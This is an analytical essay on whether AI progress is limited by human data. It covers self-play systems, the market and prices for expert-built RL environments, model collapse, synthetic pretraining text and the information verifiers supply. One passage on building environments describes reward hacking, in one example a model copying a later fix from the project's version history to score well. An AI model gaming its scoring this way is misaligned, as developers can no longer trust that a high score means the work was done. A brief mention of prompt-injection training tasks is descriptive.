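Pretraining also influences which exercises a model generates. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models for 1,000 tasks each without giving them examples, and found that each model favoured different kinds. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. The most varied set produced without examples scored 12.0. When they gave a model a pool of existing tasks to draw on, the score rose to 29.1, higher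 than the pool's own 20.0. A small amount of outside data can therefore widen the range of tasks a model generates, which counts against the claim that it needs none.

People also choose the subject, write the prompts and scoring rules, build the verifier and decide from test results when to stop, though none of this counts as training data. Yu and colleagues find that most self-play studies concern subjects with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on self-generated data works for code and mathematics but deteriorates where there is no reliable way to check the answers.

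Absolute Zero and R-Zero could therefore help meet the second of the three conditions, that human-made tasks and demonstrations no longer limit post-training, at least in mathematics and programming. They do not supply text for pretraining, so meeting the first condition requires other methods, such as rewriting web pages. They could still make a text shortage matter less by improving models further after pretraining. By design, they cannot meet the third condition, that a model needs no human data even as a starting point. AlphaZero met that condition for board games, and Ineffable Intelligence is trying to meet it for everything else.

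## The case that the shortage moves to expert work

Most paid work lacks the easily checked answers that Absolute Zero and R-Zero rely on. No program can check whether a lawyer has revised a contract well, and the public web has few records of how lawyers decide what to change. Some researchers and data companies therefore expect raw text to matter less, and expert demonstrations, hard tasks and well-built RL environments to become the scarce human input.

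### From cheap labels to skilled work

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) made this argument in *Sweatshop data is over*, written for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments for software engineering. "Sweatshop data" is their name for the labels and short texts that contractors produced in bulk, often for a few dollars an hour. This data was enough to teach early models the basics. By mid-2025 models had mastered those but struggled with long projects, such as managing a large piece of software.

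Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an infrastructure engineer, whose systems have to survive failures, resist attacks and cope with growing demand. A test that only checks whether a system runs under controlled conditions misses most of that job. They attribute the faults of coding tools at the time to training that mainly rewarded code for passing simple tests. They want developers to replace fixed datasets with interactive software, and contractors with full-time specialists who spend months on a set of tasks. They argue that the bottleneck is what these specialists know but have never written down.

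Besiroglu and colleagues also draw a different lesson from board games than Silver and Sutton do. AlphaGo Zero took more training compute than OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, but it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference to training data. This supports the claim that a model learns what its data covers, but it is weaker support for the claim that experts must supply the data, because GPT-3 learned mostly from text that nobody had commissioned.

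Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Depue calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI and thinks developers are close to using it up, along with the hard mathematics and coding tasks that people had already put online. Much of the remaining knowledge is in company files or in people's heads. Better learning methods might let a model learn from less data, but they cannot replace data that doesn't exist. Depue therefore expects the pace of automation to depend on how fast developers can collect data about each kind of work. Depue proposes a census of missing data, large-scale licensing, and buying whole companies for their records.

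Depue's main evidence is that models are better at programming than at accounting or legal advice, a gap the essay attributes to the greater amount of data on code. But code also comes with tests that run in seconds, so the gap may be due as much to easy checking as to plentiful data. If so, a better way of checking legal work could help more than another archive of contracts.

### Building an environment

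The builder starts by choosing a task that is useful and has a result someone can judge. 黄 and 王 (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, contrast two office tasks. In one, the model enters invoices into an expenses system, and the dates and amounts either match or don't. In the other, a manager asks only for a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to work out from chats, emails and a calendar who the person is and when both are free.

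For the second task the builder needs a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system for an imaginary company. These have to respond to whatever the model does, even if the builder didn't expect it, and reset before the next attempt. Some vendors buy the records of failed companies to make the contents realistic. One vendor, Humanlaya, looks for firms that had about 100 employees at their peak.

Next, the builder needs tests. For a coding task, the builder can take a bug that programmers have already fixed and use the tests they wrote at the time. At least one test should fail before the fix, all the failing tests should pass after it, and the fix should break nothing that worked before. For the Shanghai trip, checking that the model sent an email is not enough, because the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked the attachment. Experts therefore write a rubric, a list of conditions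 for a good result that another model can check one at a time. Some tasks need 40 or 50 conditions, and a few need around 100.

The builder then looks for loopholes that would let a model score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding environment, for example, the project's version history may still contain the later fix, and the model can copy it. Builders have to revise the scoring many times before a high score reliably means that the model did the work.

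Last, the builder sets the difficulty. As in Absolute Zero, a task is useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail. When a model solves a task with probability p and makes n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Hard tasks are therefore usable but take far more compute. Barber and Denain, who gathered evidence from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that buyers want a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, a second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to prove that it can be done. A good set also includes easier tasks, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

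### What developers buy, and from whom

Barber and Denain's sources worked at environment startups, leading AI companies and smaller new ones. Several agreed that a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task can, rarely, cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like the messaging service Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

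Prices in China are similar. AI companies there pay as much as 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, according to 黄 and 王, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work.

A task often costs less than the compute a developer spends training on it. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that RL training uses $2,400 of compute per task. A buyer who chooses a cheap task with a loophole can therefore waste more on compute than they saved on the price.

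Mathematics and coding came first, and demand is now growing for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic has contracts with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites and is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees saw substantially more of this in-house work across the industry.

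Engineers build the software, and specialists in each field usually design the tasks and write the expected answers. Many of these specialists work through Mercor, which pairs professionals such as doctors and lawyers with AI companies. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. Besiroglu and colleagues' prediction about full-time staff has not held up well so far, since Mercor has grown quickly by supplying contractors.

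### Whether skilled people limit supply

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several of the leading AI companies. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, McIntyre says the work is heavily bottlenecked by human expertise. Trajectory Labs makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Writing good tasks takes people skilled at such attacks, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". McIntyre also warns that companies that expand too quickly "just produce slop".

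One founder, however, told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficulty lies in managing them and checking their work. A researcher added that contractors may ask a language model to do the job. Experts may be harder to find in some fields than in others, because there are far more competent accountants than elite security testers. A shortage of elite testers lasts until more people learn the skill, but better tools and managers could ease a shortage of quality control within months.

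Buyers have reason to complain about data quality. 黄 and 王 report that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks checked had real problems. Chinese developers have begun training models with and without purchased data to see whether the data helps, and have blacklisted some vendors.

Most of the people who describe expertise as the bottleneck also sell it. Mercor, for example, estimates that leading AI companies have only 2 to 5% of the data they need, a figure that would justify many more years of sales. Barber and Denain's account is more persuasive on this point because some of their sources worked for buyers, and buyers and sellers largely agreed about prices and quality problems.

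### Spending on data and on compute

Depue puts spending on data from outside vendors at roughly $7 billion a year in mid-2026. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, a large and long-established vendor, had revenue of around $1 billion a year in 2025. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which draws on The Information's report of a financial document. In September 2025 The Information also reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. These amounts overlap, because one company's spending is another's revenue.

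Compute costs far more. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a figure from Anthropic's stock-market filing, and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a later one. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) gives the figure for the cloud companies.

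| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from all outside vendors | 2026, yearly rate | About $7 billion |
| Mercor's revenue | First half of 2026 | $614 million |
| OpenAI's training | 2025 | Over $9 billion |
| OpenAI's training | 2026, forecast | Up to $19 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
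| Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies | 2026, forecast | Over $750 billion, about 75% of it for AI |

Anthropic thus spent more on compute in three months than the whole industry pays data vendors in a year. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic also uses compute to serve customers, and the vendor total leaves out data work inside AI companies, which may be large. People familiar with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, told 黄 and 王 that nine in ten of its researchers work on data.

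Also, only part of the vendors' revenue pays for expertise. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, cautions that Mercor's headline revenue is counted before it pays its experts. The experts receive about two-thirds, or some $410 million of the first-half figure.

Rising spending shows that developers still find human data worth buying, but they would have good reason to buy it even if progress could continue without it, only more slowly or at a higher cost. For example, a developer that spends $19 billion on training compute would recover $1 billion spent on environments if the environments made that compute just over 5% more useful.

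Depue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, reasoning that data and compute are equally important. But equal importance doesn't imply equal spending. Web text was essential to earlier models and cost developers very little. The amount of data needed is also uncertain. One team told 黄 and 王 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can bring a model to a high standard in one field. At $200 to $2,000 each, those examples would cost $2 million to $200 million. Covering the 800 or so occupations that Foody counts in the United States would then be a one-time cost of $1.6 billion to $160 billion. Spending would reach Depue's forecast only if the cost were near the top of that range, or if the data went out of date and had to be replaced.

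### How much models can build themselves

Critics of this view reply that models are taking over the building work too, with coding furthest along. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 code changes from about 30,000 public projects. It kept changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, and the pipeline ran the tests before and after each change. This produced 21,336 usable tasks, just under 5% of the original changes.

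Another system, SWE-smith, creates tasks by breaking working code. A model adds subtle errors, or a program makes changes such as removing a loop or swapping two branches. The system keeps the changes that make at least one existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading developers to combine both methods. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. At the prices that Barber and Denain report, buying that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

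Both systems still depend on human data. Programmers wrote the projects and tests, and SWE-rebench also relies on their fixes. But the programmers did this work for other reasons, so the systems' developers didn't have to wait for experts. That weakens the case for a shortage in programming.

Other fields have fewer ready-made tests. People still write most rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel, though some companies are trying to have models do it. More often, experts do a small part of the work and machines multiply it. Developers who buy 100,000 items may rewrite them into 300,000. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes how Snorkel AI, a data company, has experts set rules and provide a few real examples, from which programs and models produce the rest. In a project with a New York cancer centre, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, then labelled 3,200 records by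 hand to check and refine the rules. The resulting model identified a type of cancer with 93% accuracy.

Developers may already spend about as much on making data as on buying it. Transformer cites guesses that around 20% of compute goes into generating data. For OpenAI, 20% of $19 billion would be $3.8 billion, more than half of what the whole industry pays vendors. The self-play experiments give more direct evidence than these spending estimates of how much models gain from tasks they write for themselves.

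### What prices would reveal

Total spending is a poor test of scarcity because it combines price with quantity. It would rise if experts became scarcer and charged more, but also if tasks became cheap and developers bought ten times as many.

The price of a task of fixed quality and difficulty would be more informative. If that price rose while the number of tasks hardly grew, a shortage of experts would be limiting supply. If it fell while developers trained on more tasks and the models kept improving, the critics would be right. The range of $200 to $2,000 covers only one point in time. An increase in the average price would prove little because buyers keep asking for harder tasks.

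Another sign is how much of the vendors' revenue goes to people. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030, according to 茄子. Expert pay is the main cost, so Mercor seems to expect to spend a smaller share of its revenue on people. It may plan to have models do more of the work, but it also hopes to sell more to ordinary businesses, which could raise margins without changing how it makes data.

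Data's share of developers' budgets also matters, and it is probably falling. To reach $100 billion by 2030, vendor spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year. Mercor is close to that pace, expecting its annualised revenue to grow from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by December. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If data were the main constraint and money could relieve it, developers should be shifting their budgets towards data. McIntyre's warning about slop suggests that money may not relieve it, because developers want to buy more good tasks but cannot get them. Rising prices for exclusive contracts and for the best specialists would support this explanation.

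A fall in vendors' revenue would be harder to interpret, because the same experts could be doing the same work directly for the companies that build AI models. Mercor gets about 91% of its revenue from such companies, and several of them are hiring their own data teams.

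## Can generated text replace human text in pretraining?

Expert tasks and self-play improve a model after pretraining, but they don't add to the supply of pretraining text. Developers can try to increase that supply by having models write more text. The best-known objection is that models trained on the output of earlier models can get steadily worse.

### How models collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes two phases of model collapse, the decline that occurs when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Models first lose rare content, such as unusual words and facts. Later their output loses most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data.

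The main cause is sampling. Any finite sample misses some rare things, and a model trained on that sample cannot learn them. The model's own output is another finite sample, which misses more. Models also add errors when they are too simple for the data or imperfectly fitted in training.

A bell curve shows the effect in miniature. Start with a curve whose variance, a measure of its width, is 1. Draw 100 values from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new curve. Then discard the old values, draw 100 from the new curve and repeat. Values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance comes out 1% too low on average each time. After 100 generations the expected variance is

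(99/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The average variance over many runs then stays at 1, but only because a few runs end with a very large variance. The typical run still ends at about 0.36, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with the correction.

Larger samples slow model collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that a bell curve takes roughly as many generations to collapse as there are values in each sample. With 10,000 values instead of 100, the expected variance would still be 99% of the original after 100 generations. By their formula for how long words survive, a word that occurs five times in the original text has at least a 39% chance of lasting ten generations, and one that occurs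 100 times has at least a 99.99% chance. In datasets of trillions of tokens, sampling alone would therefore take a very long time to remove anything common.

In their experiment on language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then prompted it with each 64-token block of the articles to generate the next 64 tokens. The generated text formed a dataset as large as the original, and they used it to train the next generation of the model. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original articles, while in another, each generation also trained on a random 10% of them.

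Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about each token, from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose again in later generations, though only slightly in the version that kept 10% of the original text. The writing also drifted off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

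This test used fine-tuning, and its method of generating text favoured the most probable continuations, which reduces variety. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show how much such choices matter. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became overconfident. Accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

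They traced most of the overconfidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common setting that excludes improbable words when the model writes. When they removed both, the variety of the model's answers stayed flat, although they ran that test only once. This result is mathematically expected, because a model's random samples already occur with the probabilities it assigns them, so training on them once should not, on average, change the model or improve it.

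### Keeping the human text

In the bell-curve example, each generation discards the previous data. Developers have no reason to do that, since they can keep their human text and add generated text to it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of using generated text: replacing the earlier training data or adding to it. They pretrained small models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When they replaced the previous collection with the new one, successive models got worse at predicting the original stories. When they added the new collection to everything collected so far, including the original stories, successive models did as well as before or better. Extra data alone did not explain the difference, because models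 trained on equally large but entirely generated collections still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tests whether keeping the original data helps, not whether that data needs to be human-written. With pictures of faces, keeping the originals slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explain the result with a simple linear model. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, and generation i adds only 1/i² as much error. The total then approaches a fixed limit:

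1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a bound that applies to the bell curve. If the original 100 values stay in the dataset and each new batch is added to them, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, compared with 37% after 100 generations of replacement.

Turgeman and Tirer also consider a developer who collects new data from a web that mixes human and generated text and can't tell the two apart. In their model, the estimates eventually approach the truth as long as some fixed share of the new data is human, but the share determines how fast. If less than half of each batch is generated, ten times as much data reduces the squared error in the mean about tenfold, as it would with human data alone. If 90% is generated, the same increase reduces it by only about a third.

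Accumulating data helps less if developers can train on only part of it. *Collapse or Thrive* (2025) reports that model performance declines slowly when human and generated data accumulate together but each new model trains on a fixed-size subset.

Some experiments add new human text without keeping the earlier text. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the entire previous dataset, including the human-written parts, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% to about a sixth, and with ordinary training the models got worse.

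They then changed the training to ignore any token the model already predicted with high confidence, which let models take 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they declined. The study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to Parker's *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (2026). The study shows that a steady supply of new human text may not prevent collapse if developers let generated copies replace the old text. It doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who kept the originals. The models also went over the data ten times at each stage, and Sumit and colleagues found that repetition was the main cause of overconfidence.

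Having a model filter its own output might also help prevent model collapse. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that this can work in a mathematical setting if the model keeps the text it is most confident about. In practice, confidence may be a poor filter. When Sumit and colleagues kept the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident about, overconfidence got worse, though they tried this only once.

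Collapse is therefore a real risk if a developer discards human text or lets generated text overwrite it, but keeping the human text makes the risk manageable. To relieve a shortage of human text, generated text must also improve models, not just avoid harming them.

### Rewriting pages and writing textbooks

The most common way to generate pretraining text is rewriting, in which a model reads a web page and produces a new version of it, such as a clear encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. The model takes the content from the page and supplies the wording and structure. Developers rarely train a model on its own unprompted output.

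Textbook-style generation depends more on the model. A developer gives it a topic or a few keywords and asks for a chapter with explanations, examples and exercises. The facts come from the model's own training, so it can write without a source page, but it can also make things up. Microsoft, whose Phi models rely heavily on this kind of text, reports that it improves reasoning but acknowledges weaker factual grounding.

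In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues tested both methods at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 models, each with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text, and the human text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The training data was 0, 33, 67 or 100% synthetic, and they measured how well the models predicted other human text.

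| Synthetic share | Rewritten web pages | Textbook-style text |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Clearly better than web text alone | Better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens |
| 67% | About as good as 33%, slightly worse in larger models | Worse than web text alone |
| 100% | No better than web text alone | Much worse than web text alone |

With large datasets, models trained on one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text. A finer search with about 400 more models found that the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. Rewritten text from an 8-billion-parameter model worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement and was sometimes worse.

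The speed-up is weaker evidence about scarcity than it seems, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. Rewriting makes carelessly written pages clearer, and a developer could get part of the same benefit by filtering those pages out. Web text was also plentiful in the experiment, so the result shows that rewritten text can improve a dataset, but not how much human text it can replace when developers have no more to add.

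The same question applies to BeyondWeb, a rewriting system that DatologyAI described in 2025. DatologyAI reported that training was up to 7.7 times faster with BeyondWeb than with open web data, and 2.7 times faster than with an earlier synthetic dataset from Nvidia. The second figure is the better guide to the quality of the rewriting method. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in both figures.

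Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, looked for a point at which more generated text stops helping. They built SynthLLM, which extracts concepts from several documents and combines them into new material. In mathematics, performance improved along a predictable curve as they generated more text, then levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. If other subjects behave similarly, a developer that can pay for more generated text will gain little from it beyond a certain amount.

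### Learning from the links between documents

When an outside "teacher" model writes the text, the new model may just be learning what the teacher learned from other human text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose method in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* uses no teacher, warn that gains from a stronger teacher soon level off near the teacher's own performance.

First, a program searches the pretraining text for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it. The researchers then take a model they pretrained on the same text and train it to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Finally, they give it documents from the whole collection and have it write a related document for each, such as a blog post about a paper. Ordinary pretraining makes little use of the links between documents because it treats each one separately.

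The smallest experiment compared three versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens in total. The first trained on the same 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times. The second trained on that text 12.5 times, along with 75 billion generated tokens. The third trained on 200 billion tokens of distinct human text, to show what an ample supply would achieve. Two larger experiments had a budget of 1 trillion tokens, with 50 billion distinct tokens as the limited supply and 482 billion as the ample one. The table gives the average accuracy on question-answering tests.

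| Model and training budget | Repeated human text | Gain from adding generated text | Gain from ample human text | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 49% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% |

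Generated text gave about half the benefit of new human text. It helped less with the basic task of predicting web text the model had not seen, achieving about half of the possible improvement in perplexity in the smallest experiment but only 17% and 29% in the two larger ones. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to generate the text.

### Spending compute instead of data

A developer who runs short of text can also try to train a model that learns more from each page. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how far this could go with unlimited compute. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about a thousandth of what Kang and colleagues used in their largest runs.

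With the usual settings, training larger models or repeating the text more often helped at first but then made results worse, because the models memorised the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The main remedy was stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. The best setting was up to 30 times stronger than usual. The loss then kept falling as models grew, approaching a projected limit of 3.43.

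Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text, and three models with 300 million parameters each beat the projected limit for a single model of any size. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the projected limit for larger groups of larger models.

That figure describes infinitely many, infinitely large models, so nobody has trained a system that reaches it. But Kim and colleagues achieved part of the gain in practice by training a single small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

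In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added another technique to strong weight decay. The model trains on each passage twice, once as written and once with randomly chosen words hidden, so it cannot rely on memorised details of the context. This helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues also showed that a shortage of text raises loss more for larger models. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues misses this effect because it has separate terms for model size and data, so a shortage adds the same amount to the loss at every model size. Calculations based on that formula may therefore understate how much a text shortage would hold back the largest models.

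*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team as the infinite-compute study, tested generated text under the same conditions. The team started with the best 300-million-parameter model they could train on 200 million human tokens, and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document up to 32 times. The rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times as much human text, and the gain had almost stopped growing by the 32nd version.

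Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original last, raised the figure to 1.64. In the best method, the researchers had Llama write short explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next and inserted them into the original. This raised the figure to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

| Method | Equivalent increase in human text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
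| Hiding random words | 1.3 times | Fitted to trained models |
| 32 rewrites of each document | 1.48 times | Trained models |
| Rewrites joined into megadocs | 1.64 times | Trained models |
| Explanations inserted into documents | 1.80 times | Trained models |
| Strong weight decay and groups of models | 5.17 times | Projected limit |

These gains required about 3.7 billion generated tokens (32 rewrites of 164,000 documents, at an average of 708 tokens each). Those tokens had the same effect as 96 million additional human tokens, so replacing each human token took almost 40 generated ones. That may still be worthwhile for a developer with spare compute and no more human text.

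Some of the gains can be combined, since averaging models trained with rewritten text gave a lower projected loss than averaging models trained only on human text. But the teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B, is much stronger than the student model, and Meta trained it on far more than 200 million tokens. Some of the benefit may therefore come from that additional human text. To test this, the researchers narrowed the gap between the two models by making the student five times larger. The benefit grew, which suggests that knowledge from the teacher's additional training text doesn't explain all of it.

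### What a model cannot add

There is a general argument that none of this should work. A model learns from human text, so whatever it writes can contain no more information than that text did. Information theory has a precise version of this argument, called the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, T the human text, and S the text written by a model that has trained only on T. Then

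I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I(W; S) is the amount that S reveals about W. However a developer processes T, the result cannot reveal more about the world than T did.

The argument holds for facts. If no page in the collection mentions the height of a certain dam, a model cannot learn it by rewriting the collection. It will either omit the height or invent one, and the next model will learn any invented figure. Generated text therefore cannot fill a gap in coverage unless something else supplies the missing information. A stronger teacher model can supply it from other human text, and so can a program that runs code, which is how task-based self-play can add new information.

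But the inequality doesn't measure how easily a model can learn what the text contains. Suppose a page says that a bridge opened in 1931, twelve years after work on it began. A rewritten page that says work began in 1919 adds no information, because anyone could work out that date from the original. But a model trained to predict the next token is more likely to learn the date from the rewritten page. The inequality sets a limit for a perfect learner with unlimited time, and language models learn much less than that from each page.

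Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining is the clearest evidence for this. A model trained only on human text wrote additional documents, and a second model trained on both the same human text and those documents. The second model did better than one that had seen the human text more often. Kim and colleagues, in the megadocs paper, cite a similar case in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at recalling facts from a small set of documents after training on its own rewrites of them.

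Their explanation for the order of the megadocs follows the same idea. Reconstructing details from a summary is harder than shortening a detailed document, so putting the original last trains the model on the harder task. This may teach it more, even though the information is the same in either order.

### Whether human text still limits pretraining

The published experiments do not show that developers have met the first of the three conditions, that human text no longer limits how much pretraining they can do. They show that generated text and better training can make a fixed amount of human text go 1.3 to about 5 times as far. That can postpone a shortage, but demand that grows 2.4-fold a year would use up even a fivefold gain in about two years. To meet the condition, generated text would have to keep improving models as compute grows, without new human text.

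Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, but in the megadocs experiment they gained more from it. The results may differ because the two studies compared generated text with different alternatives. Kang and colleagues used it in place of fresh web pages, while the alternative in the megadocs experiment was to repeat pages the model had already seen. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models' performance drops more when distinct text is scarce. If this explanation is right, generated text will become a better option as human text runs out.

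None of these experiments comes near the size of the largest models. Yang and colleagues ran the largest, with 6 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Developers do use generated text in larger models, and Kim and colleagues cite Olmo 3 and Kimi K2 among the examples. But nobody can tell from a finished model how good it would have been with more human text instead. Kang and colleagues say their findings need testing above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

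A decisive experiment could use three models with 100 billion parameters, each trained on 20 trillion tokens.

- The first would see 2 trillion distinct human tokens ten times, with the best available weight decay.
- The second would have the same 2 trillion human tokens, plus text from a generator trained only on them.
- The third would have 20 trillion distinct human tokens.

Each run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. All three runs and generating the text would together need less than a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. A leading developer could run this experiment, and may already have run a similar one without publishing it.

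If the second model matched the third, including on rare facts and unusual writing, developers could do without nine-tenths of the human text at that scale. They would then need to repeat the experiment with ten times the compute and the same 2 trillion human tokens. If the second model matched the third again, human text would no longer be limiting pretraining. Otherwise, generated text would only have postponed the limit.

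## Do self-generated tasks keep improving a model?

Unlike rewritten text, self-play can add new information, because a system outside the model, such as a Python interpreter, provides feedback on what the model writes. But the early gains of Absolute Zero and R-Zero came from fairly short training runs. In 2026, several groups trained such systems for longer and studied why most of them stall.

### What a verifier adds

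Training a model once on all its own answers teaches it nothing on average, but training it only on those a verifier marks correct makes correct answers more likely, because the selection comes from outside the model.

How much a check adds depends on how uncertain its result is. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, one check supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

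bits of information, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A check supplies a full bit when p is 0.5, about 0.14 bits when p is 0.02, and nothing when the result is certain. This is one reason why self-play systems look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

Running a program can give a model new information, because the model often can't work out the output by reasoning alone, although a perfect reasoner could. A laboratory experiment can provide information that even a perfect reasoner couldn't have worked out beforehand.

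R-Zero uses agreement among the model's own answers instead of a verifier. This agreement adds no outside information, so it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Chen and colleagues rank the signals used in self-improvement from formal verifiers, the strongest, to a model's assessment of its own work, the weakest. They find that demonstrated improvements follow the same order.

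### Keeping bad tasks out

A verifier can check tasks as well as answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared these two uses with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. Their filter allowed a program into training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, a check also used in Absolute Zero. They scored predictions either against Python's output or by agreement among 16 answers, and tested each scoring method with and without the filter. They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one output.

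| Filter on tasks | How answers were scored | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Against the true output | 71% | 61% |
| On | By agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
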